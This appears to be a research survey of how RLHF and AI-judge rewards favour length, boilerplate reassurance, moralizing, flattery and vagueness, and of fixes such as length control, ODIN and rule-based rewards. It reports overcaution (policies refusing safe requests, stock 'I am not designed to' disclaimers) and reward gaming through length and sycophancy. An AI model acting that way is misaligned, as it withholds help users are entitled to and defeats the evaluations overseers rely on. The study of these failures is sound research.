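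Later work has applied the method to other fields and languages. *SciArena* (2025) controls for length and formatting in researchers' votes on answers about scientific literature, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies a similar control to votes from Compar:IA, a French arena.

### What length control misses

The length-controlled win rate still depends on how long a model's answers are. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trained Llama 3 8B to respect word limits, then measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval under different limits. The score ranged from 23% to 29% with the same weights. At the best length, the model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a considerably stronger system. The original Llama 3 8B scored 22.9%.

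The paper treats this range as evidence that developers can still manipulate the metric. But very short answers may also be worse, in which case some of the variation reflects real differences in quality. Either way, two policies could differ by a few points only because their responses usually differ in length. Comparing full curves of score against length, as the developers of the preference model ODIN did, shows this more clearly than comparing a single score for each model.

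The regression predicts the result when both answers are the same length, but reinforcement learning may produce a policy whose answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's. Few comparisons then have a length difference near zero, so the prediction depends heavily on the assumed tanh shape and can be less reliable. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the same kind of regression but notes that it is difficult to choose a functional form in advance, so it groups the data into bins and smooths the results.

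Length control can also penalise answers that deserve to be long. Suppose a policy learns to add a necessary warning whenever a question involves medicines. Its longer answers will win more often, and the regression may attribute part of that success to length. Setting the length difference to zero then removes credit that the policy earned. Soumik's judges almost always preferred a thorough answer to a shortened version, and adjusting for length would count some of that preference as bias. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if the models wrote answers of equal length.

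*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports a judge's comparisons of 600 pairs of reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. The trained model's traces were slightly longer on average, at 10,367 characters against 9,767. But the same pattern of lengths went with opposite win rates. Longer traces won when the extra text added useful reasoning and could lose when it was merely wordy, so a single coefficient for length cannot separate the two cases.

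The correction also does not remove the judge's other preferences, such as for lists or its own writing. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression could include such features, but only those that researchers have thought to measure. One policy trained against an AI judge scored highly even under style control by gaming the judge in another way.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) show in *RainbowPO* how much results can depend on the judge. They trained Llama 3 8B with several variants of DPO and had two judges compare the resulting models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

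| Training method | Average answer length | GPT-4 Turbo judge, raw | GPT-4 Turbo judge, controlled | Llama 3 70B judge, raw | Llama 3 70B judge, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2,284 | 43.9% | 43.7% | 58.2% | 60.1% |
| SimPO | 1,843 | 44.6% | 48.4% | 56.5% | 60.9% |
| RainbowPO | 1,878 | 47.9% | 51.7% | 59.7% | 63.9% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SimPO and DPO had nearly the same raw win rate, but SimPO led by almost five points with length control. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, SimPO's length-controlled lead was less than one point, and DPO had the higher raw win rate. RainbowPO came first in every column, so its advantage is more credible than SimPO's lead over DPO.

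### Length control in recent papers

Papers on training methods now often report both raw and length-controlled win rates. *SP^2DPO* (2026) does so with the official AlpacaEval procedure. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports the average length alongside the controlled win rate, so readers can check whether a method made the answers shorter or only scored well after the adjustment.

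Raw and length-controlled win rates do not always favour the same method. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains preference models to ignore traits such as length. On AlpacaEval, a rival method had a higher raw win rate, but the new method had the best length-controlled one. The paper concludes that its policies are better aligned for reasons other than verbosity. That conclusion depends on the length correction being accurate, because the rival won more often without it.

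*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses length control more thoroughly. It compares ways of limiting length during reinforcement learning, using policies based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One policy, trained without a length adjustment, wrote much longer answers than the others. The paper scores the policies on Arena-Hard with and without length control, using the same answers and verdicts, so only the calculation differs. A second judge also graded the same answers. The two judges gave quite different absolute scores but ranked the four training methods in the same order. This agreement makes it less likely that the ranking reflects one judge's peculiarities, although the two may share a bias.

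## Changing the reward to stop length growth

A length-controlled win rate corrects a model's score after training, but the policy still writes long answers. To stop the growth, developers have to change the reward used in training, which is called reward shaping. A fixed penalty per word would be enough only if the judge's bonus per word were constant and longer answers were never better.

### Penalizing length directly

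Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length term to DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. They trained OpenChat 3.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds. The first round used pairs from Nectar, a public data set in which GPT-4 had ranked the answers. In each later round, the latest policy wrote two answers to every prompt, and the preference model Starling-RM-34B picked the better one. Starling-RM-34B had been trained on Nectar, so the policy was still learning indirectly from GPT-4's judgments.

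Without the length term, the average answer length reached about 5,600 by the third round, versus about 2,000 for GPT-4. The paper gives no unit, but the GPT-4 figure matches AlpacaEval's character count. Liu and colleagues describe these long answers as repetitive and needlessly complex.

Their modified loss is

loss = −log σ(β × preference margin + α × length margin)

Here σ is the logistic function. The preference margin measures how much the current round has raised the log-probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. The length margin is the winner's token count minus the loser's, and α is 0.02. At the start of a round the preference margin is zero. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, the sum is 2 and σ gives 0.88. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the sum is −2 and σ gives 0.12. The update is proportional to one minus this value, so it is about seven times as strong for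 the pair with the shorter winner.

| | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 17.7% | 1,376 |
| Round 1 (no length term) | 30.5% | 29.4% | 2,058 |
| Round 2 | 41.7% | 42.1% | 1,938 |
| Round 3 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, never using the length term | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 |

The length term clearly stopped the growth, but it is less certain that it made the answers better, because GPT-4 both ranked the preference model's training data and judged the answers on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, the length term raised the three-round policy's score from 18.1% to 20.7%, but a single round of ordinary DPO scored 22.1%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 73.7% after round 1 to 66.4% after round 2, the first round with the length term. The paper does not report GSM8K accuracy for a policy trained without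 the term, so the extra round of training could also explain the drop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that length and verbosity differ, and suggest training a model to detect verbosity and penalizing that instead.

### Separating length inside the preference model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove length from the preference model's score before reinforcement learning began. An ordinary preference model turns its internal representation of an answer into one number. ODIN has two output layers, or heads, which produce a quality score and a length score. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, while an extra loss pulls the heads apart:

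length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term pushes the weights of the two heads to be perpendicular, so that they use different features of the answer. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

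Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary preference model, and accuracy on unseen comparisons was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%. However, the quality head still somewhat favored longer answers. It matched the human choice in 82% of pairs where people chose the longer answer, but in only 45% of pairs where they chose the shorter one, up from 39% for the ordinary model.

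Chen and colleagues trained many policies with each method, varying the settings, and plotted each policy's score against the average length of its answers. GPT-4 scored each policy by comparing its answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's. They compared the best score each method reached at each length, so a method could not look better just by producing longer answers. ODIN's best scores were higher than the ordinary preference model's at every average length from 210 tokens up, with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. Eight students who rated answers of matched length also preferred ODIN's.

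In the same plots, the simpler remedy of subtracting a constant amount per token from the reward helped, but less than ODIN did. However, Chen and colleagues ran fewer experiments with it. Another simple remedy, a stronger KL penalty, also kept answers short but lowered the policy's score.

### Training pairs that vary length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, built training pairs by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers from 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. Each rewrite was meant to change either the length or the content of an answer, but not both. For example, the model added or deleted filler to change only the length, and dropped details to change only the content. A classifier filtered out rewrites that had changed the wrong property.

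Kim and colleagues next looked for comparisons that length had decided. A reference model with 3 billion parameters chose between the two original answers, then chose again each time a rewrite changed the length of one of them. They counted a comparison as length-biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the model's choice, and 23,651 of 49,861 comparisons (47%) met this criterion.

Suppose the reference model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A had been cut to B's length. The new training data then include one pair in which B beats the shortened A, and another in which A beats an equally long version of itself with worse content. This relabelling assumes that the small reference model judges correctly once the lengths match, and that cutting A removed nothing useful.

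Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a preference model on the resulting 412,286 pairs, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against it, and compared the policy's answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Policy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Original preference model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| Preference model fine-tuned on the new pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |
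| ODIN, rebuilt at the same size | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |

The rise in the raw win rate is the most persuasive result, because it came with answers about half as long and does not depend on a length correction. The fine-tuned preference model was still weak, averaging 51% on the first version of RewardBench, which tests whether a preference model picks the better of two answers. On pairs where Chatbot Arena voters had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, so it had stopped favouring length but was still no better than chance. It is unclear what else it rewarded that improved the policy so much.

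The ODIN row suggests that removing length from the reward is not enough when the remaining signal is poor. The ODIN policy wrote the shortest answers and did worse than it had before reinforcement learning. However, Kim and colleagues built their own version of ODIN on a smaller model than the original, so this result is weak evidence about ODIN at its original size.

### Rescaling rewards within a group

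The last of these methods changes the reward during GRPO. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that subtracting a penalty gives the policy a way to gain reward without doing the task, because it can always write less. In their experiments, every penalty strength they tried produced rapid shortening and a falling task reward. Their method, GR3, multiplies the reward instead:

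rescaled reward = reward ÷ (1 + α × answer's length ÷ group's average length)

With the paper's setting of α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one twice as long keeps 60%, and an extremely short one keeps nearly all of it. A one-line answer can therefore outscore an average-length answer only if its reward is at least three quarters as high. If the penalty were subtracted instead, a large enough one would let a worthless one-line answer win. Measuring length against the group's average instead of a fixed limit also allows longer answers to prompts that need them.

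GRPO's normalization weakens this protection when every answer in a group earns the same reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the reward's influence, and length alone determines which answers the update favours. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward, but they keep groups in which every answer earns the same lower reward.

They choose the largest α for which, at the start of training, an answer with the group's highest reward and average length almost always scores at least the group's mean after rescaling. Setting α to 1.0 made answers much shorter but limited the improvement over the starting model.

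The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a publicly released preference model with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues took the difference between the model's scores for each answer and a reference answer, then converted it to a number between 0 and 1. AI judges graded the policies only after training, on two benchmarks.

| Policy | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
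|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| with plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| with GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| with plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| with GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, but almost none of the score gain depended on the extra length. With Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score fell as answers became 2.7 times as long. Under GR3, answers grew and then shrank during training, which is consistent with the policy initially needing some extra length to improve.

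### Whether the fixes apply to AI judges

None of these four experiments had an AI judge score the answers directly during reinforcement learning. Length-regularized DPO comes closest, since its preference model was trained on GPT-4's rankings. ODIN was trained on human comparisons. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers, not to judge them.

The DPO length term needs only a verdict on each pair, and GR3 needs only a positive reward, so both could use a judge's output unchanged. ODIN and the counterfactual pairs change how a preference model learns, so using them with a judge would require retraining the judge. Some methods that train with AI judges have included length control, such as *SERL*, which uses length-matched pairs, and Meta-Rewarding, in which the policy also acts as the judge.

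### Pressure that moves to another trait

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) object in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from the reward can make the policy exploit another, an effect they call bias substitution. Length is correlated with other traits that a preference model rewards, such as a confident tone. When length stops raising the score, training strengthens whatever else does.

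They tested it with the same preference model that Li and colleagues used. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and the reward during 600 steps of GRPO was

reward = preference model's score − λ × tokens ÷ 100

They ran four training runs each with λ at 0, 4 and 8. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
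| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the probability that the policy stated higher confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence was uninformative. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, did not change, and the policy's tendency to give in to the user did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage.

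The length penalty probably had this effect by discouraging hedging, since caveats take up words and preference models tend to score unhedged answers as more confident. But stated confidence rose only slightly, while accuracy fell substantially. The penalty may also have lowered accuracy by cutting out working or detail that helped the policy answer correctly. The experiment used one small policy and does not separate the two causes.

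Length-regularized DPO and ODIN both improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but in its multiple-choice form. In this experiment, multiple-choice accuracy held up while open answers got worse, so those improvements may not extend to open answers. The fall in GSM8K accuracy after length-regularized DPO looks similar to the decline in open answers here, though nothing shows that it has the same cause.

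Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that fits a smooth curve to a preference model's scores at different lengths and subtracts it. They applied it to five preference models and used best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the preference model picks the highest-scoring one. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest preference models now all favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Best-of-N selection depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare. The length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. A different method, from earlier work by some of the same researchers, kept its gains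 with four of the five preference models.

### Why tests of the preference model miss the problem

Researchers often check a correction on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. They represent the correction as

corrected reward = original reward − g × length

where g is the weight that length receives when a linear formula predicts the reward from length and other traits, such as confidence, in the audit answers. After the subtraction, the weight on length in those answers is exactly zero, so a check of length bias there has to succeed. The policy then trains on answers of its own, in which length may go with different traits.

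They classify a correction by comparing policies trained before and after it:

| True quality | Other unwanted traits stay the same | Another unwanted trait shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays level | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

A shift in either direction counts, so a correction that also made the policy less overconfident would count as contaminated.

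Their main theorem states that no score computed on the audit answers can tell success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection apart, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. The proof describes an answer by three numbers for length, another surface trait and quality. The preference model gives each a weight of 1, and the correction sets the weight on length to 0. If the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution and training has a KL penalty of strength β, then the correction changes the policy's averages as follows:

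change in the other trait = −covariance(length, other trait) ÷ β

change in quality = −covariance(length, quality) ÷ β

Both covariances describe answers from the starting policy. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if the policy's longer answers tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. If its longer answers hedge more, confidence rises, as it did in the GRPO experiment. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting policies with different covariances that lead to the four outcomes. The preference model, the correction and the audit answers stay the same, so every audit score is identical in all four cases.

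The theorem proves that such cases exist but does not show how common they are. It also assumes that the audit answers do not come from the starting policy. If they do, and β is known, researchers can reweight them to estimate what the trained policy would write. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produced.

### Testing the trained policy

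A second theorem shows that researchers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the unwanted traits in answers from the policies trained with and without the correction. This is almost true by definition, since those quantities define the outcomes. On open-ended prompts, researchers still have to use a substitute for true quality, such as factual accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement-learning run with the corrected reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness. They advise repeating the test with at least two starting policies of different origin, because the results depend on the starting policy. Researchers should also report how much the correction changed the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of answers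 unchanged but has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

Sycophancy also varies with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers to such questions, although sycophancy did not rise significantly in the GRPO experiment.

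The paper surveys 30 published methods, and none has enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it to another trait. True quality fell in at least one setting with five of the methods, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the paper's own retests. Studies of another twelve report better policies but do not track other traits. Tracking would cover only the traits that researchers choose to measure, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could still shift to an unmeasured one.

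## Boilerplate reassurance and moralizing in constitutional training

Reassurance and moral disapproval can raise an answer's score on almost any sensitive prompt, whether or not the user needs them. Both became a problem when Bai and colleagues trained their constitutional policies for too long.

### Teaching the policy to object

Anthropic's previous assistant, trained on human labels of harm, often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would engage with such questions and explain its objections. When a user asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the older assistant declined to respond, while the new one described racial disparities in arrests and sentencing. However, an assistant that explains its objections to every harmful request can easily start to lecture.

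The method's first stage taught this behaviour by example, through training on a model's rewrites of its own answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the other 140,335. The answering model rewrote each answer four times, each time under a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues added ordinary helpful answers to the training data to keep the policy useful.

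Some of the 16 principles for this stage called for the kind of text that later became excessive. One required the model to answer more like a "thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist". Two others required it to point out or address harmful assumptions in what the user wrote.

A published example shows how repeated revision can add moralizing. A user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision advised against theft and mentioned food banks. The model called this answer perfect in its second critique but recommended stronger discouragement in its third, and the next revision ended with a plea not to commit a crime. In its fourth critique, the model described the wording as possibly too intense for young children, and the final version told the user to act ethically and respectfully towards others at all times.

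Bai and colleagues also scored the revisions with preference models trained on human comparisons. Each round of revision scored higher for harmlessness than the one before, but helpfulness scores fell. In the samples they read, the critiques often seemed inaccurate or overstated, although the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

### Why stock phrases score well

In the second stage, the judge applied 16 further principles. It provided 182,831 labels, all for harmlessness, on prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer. Humans provided 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning used the first-stage prompts and about 965,000 new ones.

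Over-trained policies could include reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in their answers to most of the harmful prompts, which Bai and colleagues describe as an instance of Goodhart's law. In one example, a user asked whether white people are superior to other races. The policy answered no and explained that racism causes suffering. It then told the user that it was normal to wonder and that they were worthy exactly as they were, and offered to listen.

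The wording of the principles suggests why the judge would favour such text. Suppose two answers decline a request equally well, but one ends by telling the user that they matter. If the judge has to pick the less harmful answer, the extra sentence does not count against it and may look considerate. If the judge has to pick the friendlier, more cordial or more pleasant answer, as it did under several of the principles, the extra sentence is a clear advantage. Similarly, a principle that favours ethical awareness can lead the judge to prefer an answer that condemns the request over one that simply declines, because the condemnation makes ethical awareness more obvious.

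None of the principles mentions relevance or repetition. The judge also compares only two answers to one prompt, so it cannot detect that a sentence is boilerplate repeated across thousands of other answers. The preference model can therefore learn to reward the sentence almost regardless of the prompt, and the policy can raise its score by adding the sentence everywhere. This explanation is an inference, because Bai and colleagues do not trace the phrases to particular principles.

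In the paper's sample answers, the policy says "I'm here to support you" to a user whose husband hits them, which is appropriate. After suggesting therapy, it says the same to a user who asked whether Asians can be trusted. A judge could be right to reward the phrase in the first case, and the preference model could then reward it in the second too.

### Four remedies

Bai and colleagues write that their four remedies "qualitatively" seemed to produce more varied and better answers, but they do not measure how much any of them reduced harshness or boilerplate.

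One remedy was to reword the principles to discourage accusatory answers. Three of the 16 principles in the final list include such a warning, for example against answers that sound "preachy" or "condemnatory". If every principle was used equally often, a warning applied to about 34,000 of the 182,831 labels.

Bai and colleagues also drew a principle at random for each label, which they call ensembling. The closest measurement of its effect comes from the first stage, where using more principles did not raise the revisions' harmlessness scores. They believed that using more principles made the answers more varied, which would give reinforcement learning more to choose from, but they did not quantify this. *C3AI* (2025), a framework for designing and testing constitutions, cut a list of 58 principles to 15 and still produced an effective constitution.

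The other two remedies changed the labels. The gap between a preference model's scores for two answers determines the predicted probability that the first is better:

predicted probability = logistic(score of A − score of B)

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between this prediction and the judge's label, which is lowest when the two are equal. For a label p, the best gap is therefore

gap = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

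The table also gives each gap in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. The conversion formula comes from *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study at Anthropic.

| Label | Odds | Score gap | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 241 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798 |

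A soft label keeps the judge's probability, while a hard label records only the winner, so 0.55 becomes 1. Suppose the judge gives the more reassuring answer 0.55 in each of a hundred pairs that differ only in reassurance. With soft labels, the preference model learns a reward gap of 0.20 between the two answers. With hard labels, the reassuring answer wins all hundred pairs, and training keeps widening the gap because no finite gap matches a label of 1. Hard labels can thus turn a slight but consistent preference into a large reward.

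Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the judge did not reason first. They suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning they roughly matched how often it was right.

A judge that reasons first gives labels close to 0% or 100% because its reasoning usually ends by naming one of the options. The remedy was to clamp the labels to between 40% and 60%. A label of 99% then becomes 60%, which corresponds to a log-odds gap of 0.41 instead of 4.60. Clamping to between 20% and 80%, which allows a gap of up to 1.39, had helped only slightly.

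The size of the gap matters because the policy's reward is the preference model's score. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap ÷ β). If β is 1, a gap of 4.60 multiplies the odds by 99, and a gap of 0.41 multiplies them by 1.5. This fits what Bai and colleagues observed, that policies learned to give more extreme responses when the labels were not clamped.

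Clamping also discards information, because labels of 0.65 and 0.99 both become 0.60. The preference model cannot learn from them that one answer is slightly worse and another is dangerous. Clamping limits the score gap within each comparison, but gaps can add up across comparisons. If answer A scores 0.41 above B and B scores 0.41 above C, then A scores 0.82 above C, so longer training can still produce answers with extreme scores.

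Clamping the harmlessness labels probably gave helpfulness more influence over the combined score, because the human helpfulness labels recorded only which response won. This may explain some of the benefit.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished policies found the one trained with a reasoning judge and clamped labels slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained without reasoning. The comparison did not separate the effects of clamping and reasoning, and it did not measure boilerplate.

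### Stock disclaimers under a shorter constitution

Kundu and colleagues tested whether a constitution could consist of little more than an instruction to do what is best for humanity. They wrote nine versions of this principle, and a judge applied them to pairs of answers to 97,706 questions that tested for traits such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They then trained policies with 175 billion parameters.

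A policy trained against one preference model that learned only from these AI labels seemed to perform best at about step 250, then became evasive and often began its answers with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". Before this training, the policy imagined playing pranks when asked what it would do if it were invisible for a day but trapped in a big high school. By step 500, it replied to the same question that it was not designed to answer such questions and offered to find support hotlines.

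This looked like a failure on one measure but not on another. A model trained to predict human ratings of harmfulness scored this policy as the least harmful of the three that Kundu and colleagues compared. But crowdworkers, who were told to penalise evasion, gave the same policy lower harmlessness ratings late in training. An evaluation that measures only whether an answer could cause harm will count a stock disclaimer as a success.

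A second preference model also learned from an equal number of human helpfulness comparisons, and the policy trained against it avoided this evasiveness. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the missing helpfulness data was the main cause.

Their experiment also shows that soft labels are not enough to prevent stock phrases. The preference model behind the evasive policy was trained on soft labels, the judge's probabilities. For the second preference model, the researchers converted every AI label to a hard label, a plain win or loss, to match the human labels. The policy trained with this second model stayed useful, probably because human judgments of helpfulness made up half of the model's data.

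The third policy in the comparison used the 16 original principles, clamped labels and human helpfulness data. In each of nine published answers to questions about the AI's own preferences, it asks whether it has answered the question. Published answers from policies trained only for helpfulness don't do this, so the habit probably came from the constitutional preference model. This mild boilerplate appeared despite both ensembling and clamping.

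### Stock phrases from other causes

Repeated phrases do not always come from the judge. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) replicated the constitutional method on a small scale with Llama 3 8B, an open model. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful questions, which produced 10,000 conversations for the supervised stage. GPT-4o then judged pairs of new answers, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of these pairs with DPO.

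The share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HEx-PHI benchmark fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because the second-turn score fell from 5.28 to 4.28.

In some answers, the final model kept repeating a polite closing that told the user to ask further questions and have a great day. Zhang attributes this to the supervised stage, in which many of the model's rewrites contained repeated emojis. On this account, the small model learned to repeat emojis and then began repeating whole sentences, so the judge did not cause the problem. Zhang did not test this explanation by training on cleaned data. The reported scores cannot show which stage caused the repetition either, because they compare the final model with one that had gone through neither stage.

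In one of Zhang's examples, GPT-4o judged two answers to a user who had asked about the most effective bank robbers in history. One answer claimed that the subject would take too much research, and the other moralized, warning that robbery is a serious crime. Under a principle about toxicity and social bias, GPT-4o preferred the first answer, rewarding the kind of evasion that constitutional training was meant to remove. A single example cannot show how often this happened.

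Human labels can also lead to boilerplate. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number in response to messages about self-harm. The number would have been useless to people in other regions.

In another of their experiments, a policy trained with human safety labels refused every safe request in the test set. The comparisons included too few cases where refusing a safe request lost, so the preference model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the preference model's training data. The 2022 policies may have learned their reassurance in a similar way. If a misplaced comforting phrase rarely lost a comparison, the training data contained little evidence of where the phrase did not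 belong.

### Rules against judgmental refusals

Mu and colleagues argue that a general principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer, leaves too much to the judge's discretion. They instead break the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements about an answer, called propositions. One of them is that the answer contains judgmental language criticising the user's request or values. Others are that it contains a short apology, or that it complies with at least part of the request. For each proposition, the judge gives the probability that it is true. The reward is

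total reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × probability₁ + w₂ × probability₂ + …

The helpfulness score comes from a preference model trained on human comparisons. The weights w depend on the type of request because the desired answer does. The best reply to a request for criminal advice briefly apologises and says the assistant cannot help. A refusal that criticises the user ranks below this but above an answer that complies. The best reply to a message about self-harm acknowledges the user's emotional state. The developers can therefore reward reassurance where they want it without rewarding it everywhere.

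To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. The deliberate faults in these answers included judgmental language. They then chose weights so that a better-ranked answer would score at least one point higher than a worse one. A larger gap does not reduce the loss further, so this limits the gap in somewhat the same way as clamping.

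When the researchers set small weights by hand, only 2.9% of answers to requests that the policy should refuse had the ideal style. That share rose to 67.5% with weights ten times as large and to 76.7% with fitted weights.

The table compares three training methods. Refusal style comes from medium-sized policies, and the other two columns come from human evaluations of large ones.

| Training | Ideal refusal style | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
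|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 0.0% | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 93.8% | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rules | 76.7% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Human labels produced the best refusal style, but the large policy trained on them refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% under the rules. This was after Mu and colleagues had corrected the human data to stop the policy from refusing everything. Judge quality also mattered, since only the largest of the four judge sizes they tried, which marked 93.6% of propositions correctly, gave the policy both a good refusal style and few needless refusals.

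The style figures may overstate how well the rules worked, because the researchers measured style with the same propositions they used for the reward. They used different prompts and hand-checked the judge's accuracy, but they acknowledge that its errors in training and testing may be correlated. The ideal style also excludes several faults at once, so the figures do not show how much judgmental language in particular declined.

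## Confident tone, flattery and self-praise

Besides reassuring or moralizing, a policy can raise its score by flattering the user, sounding more certain than it should, using unnecessary jargon or praising its own answer. It can learn these habits only if the judge or preference model rewards them, and researchers can test for that without training a policy.

### Testing judges with rewritten answers

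Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features common in text from language models: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with users and echoing their framing). An answer full of jargon may also be longer or better informed, so to isolate each feature they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen that feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other and not with the original, because rewriting always causes small unintended changes, and these are less likely to favour one version when both have been rewritten.

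The researchers collected 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions each expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority verdict was the standard for comparison. For vagueness, the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

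Four preference models with 2 to 27 billion parameters were trained on the same public collection of comparisons. On average, they chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vaguer version in about 61%. For both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

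One pair of answers that differed in vagueness responded to a question about how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred the answer that explained particular techniques, while a preference model chose the one that mentioned many themes without developing any. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims are hard to prove wrong, so the people who labelled the training data may seldom have marked them down.

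Sycophancy showed a different pattern. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the preference models chose it slightly less often. But three language models that compared the answers directly, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. RLAIF uses this kind of model as its judge. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the rates may not apply to them.

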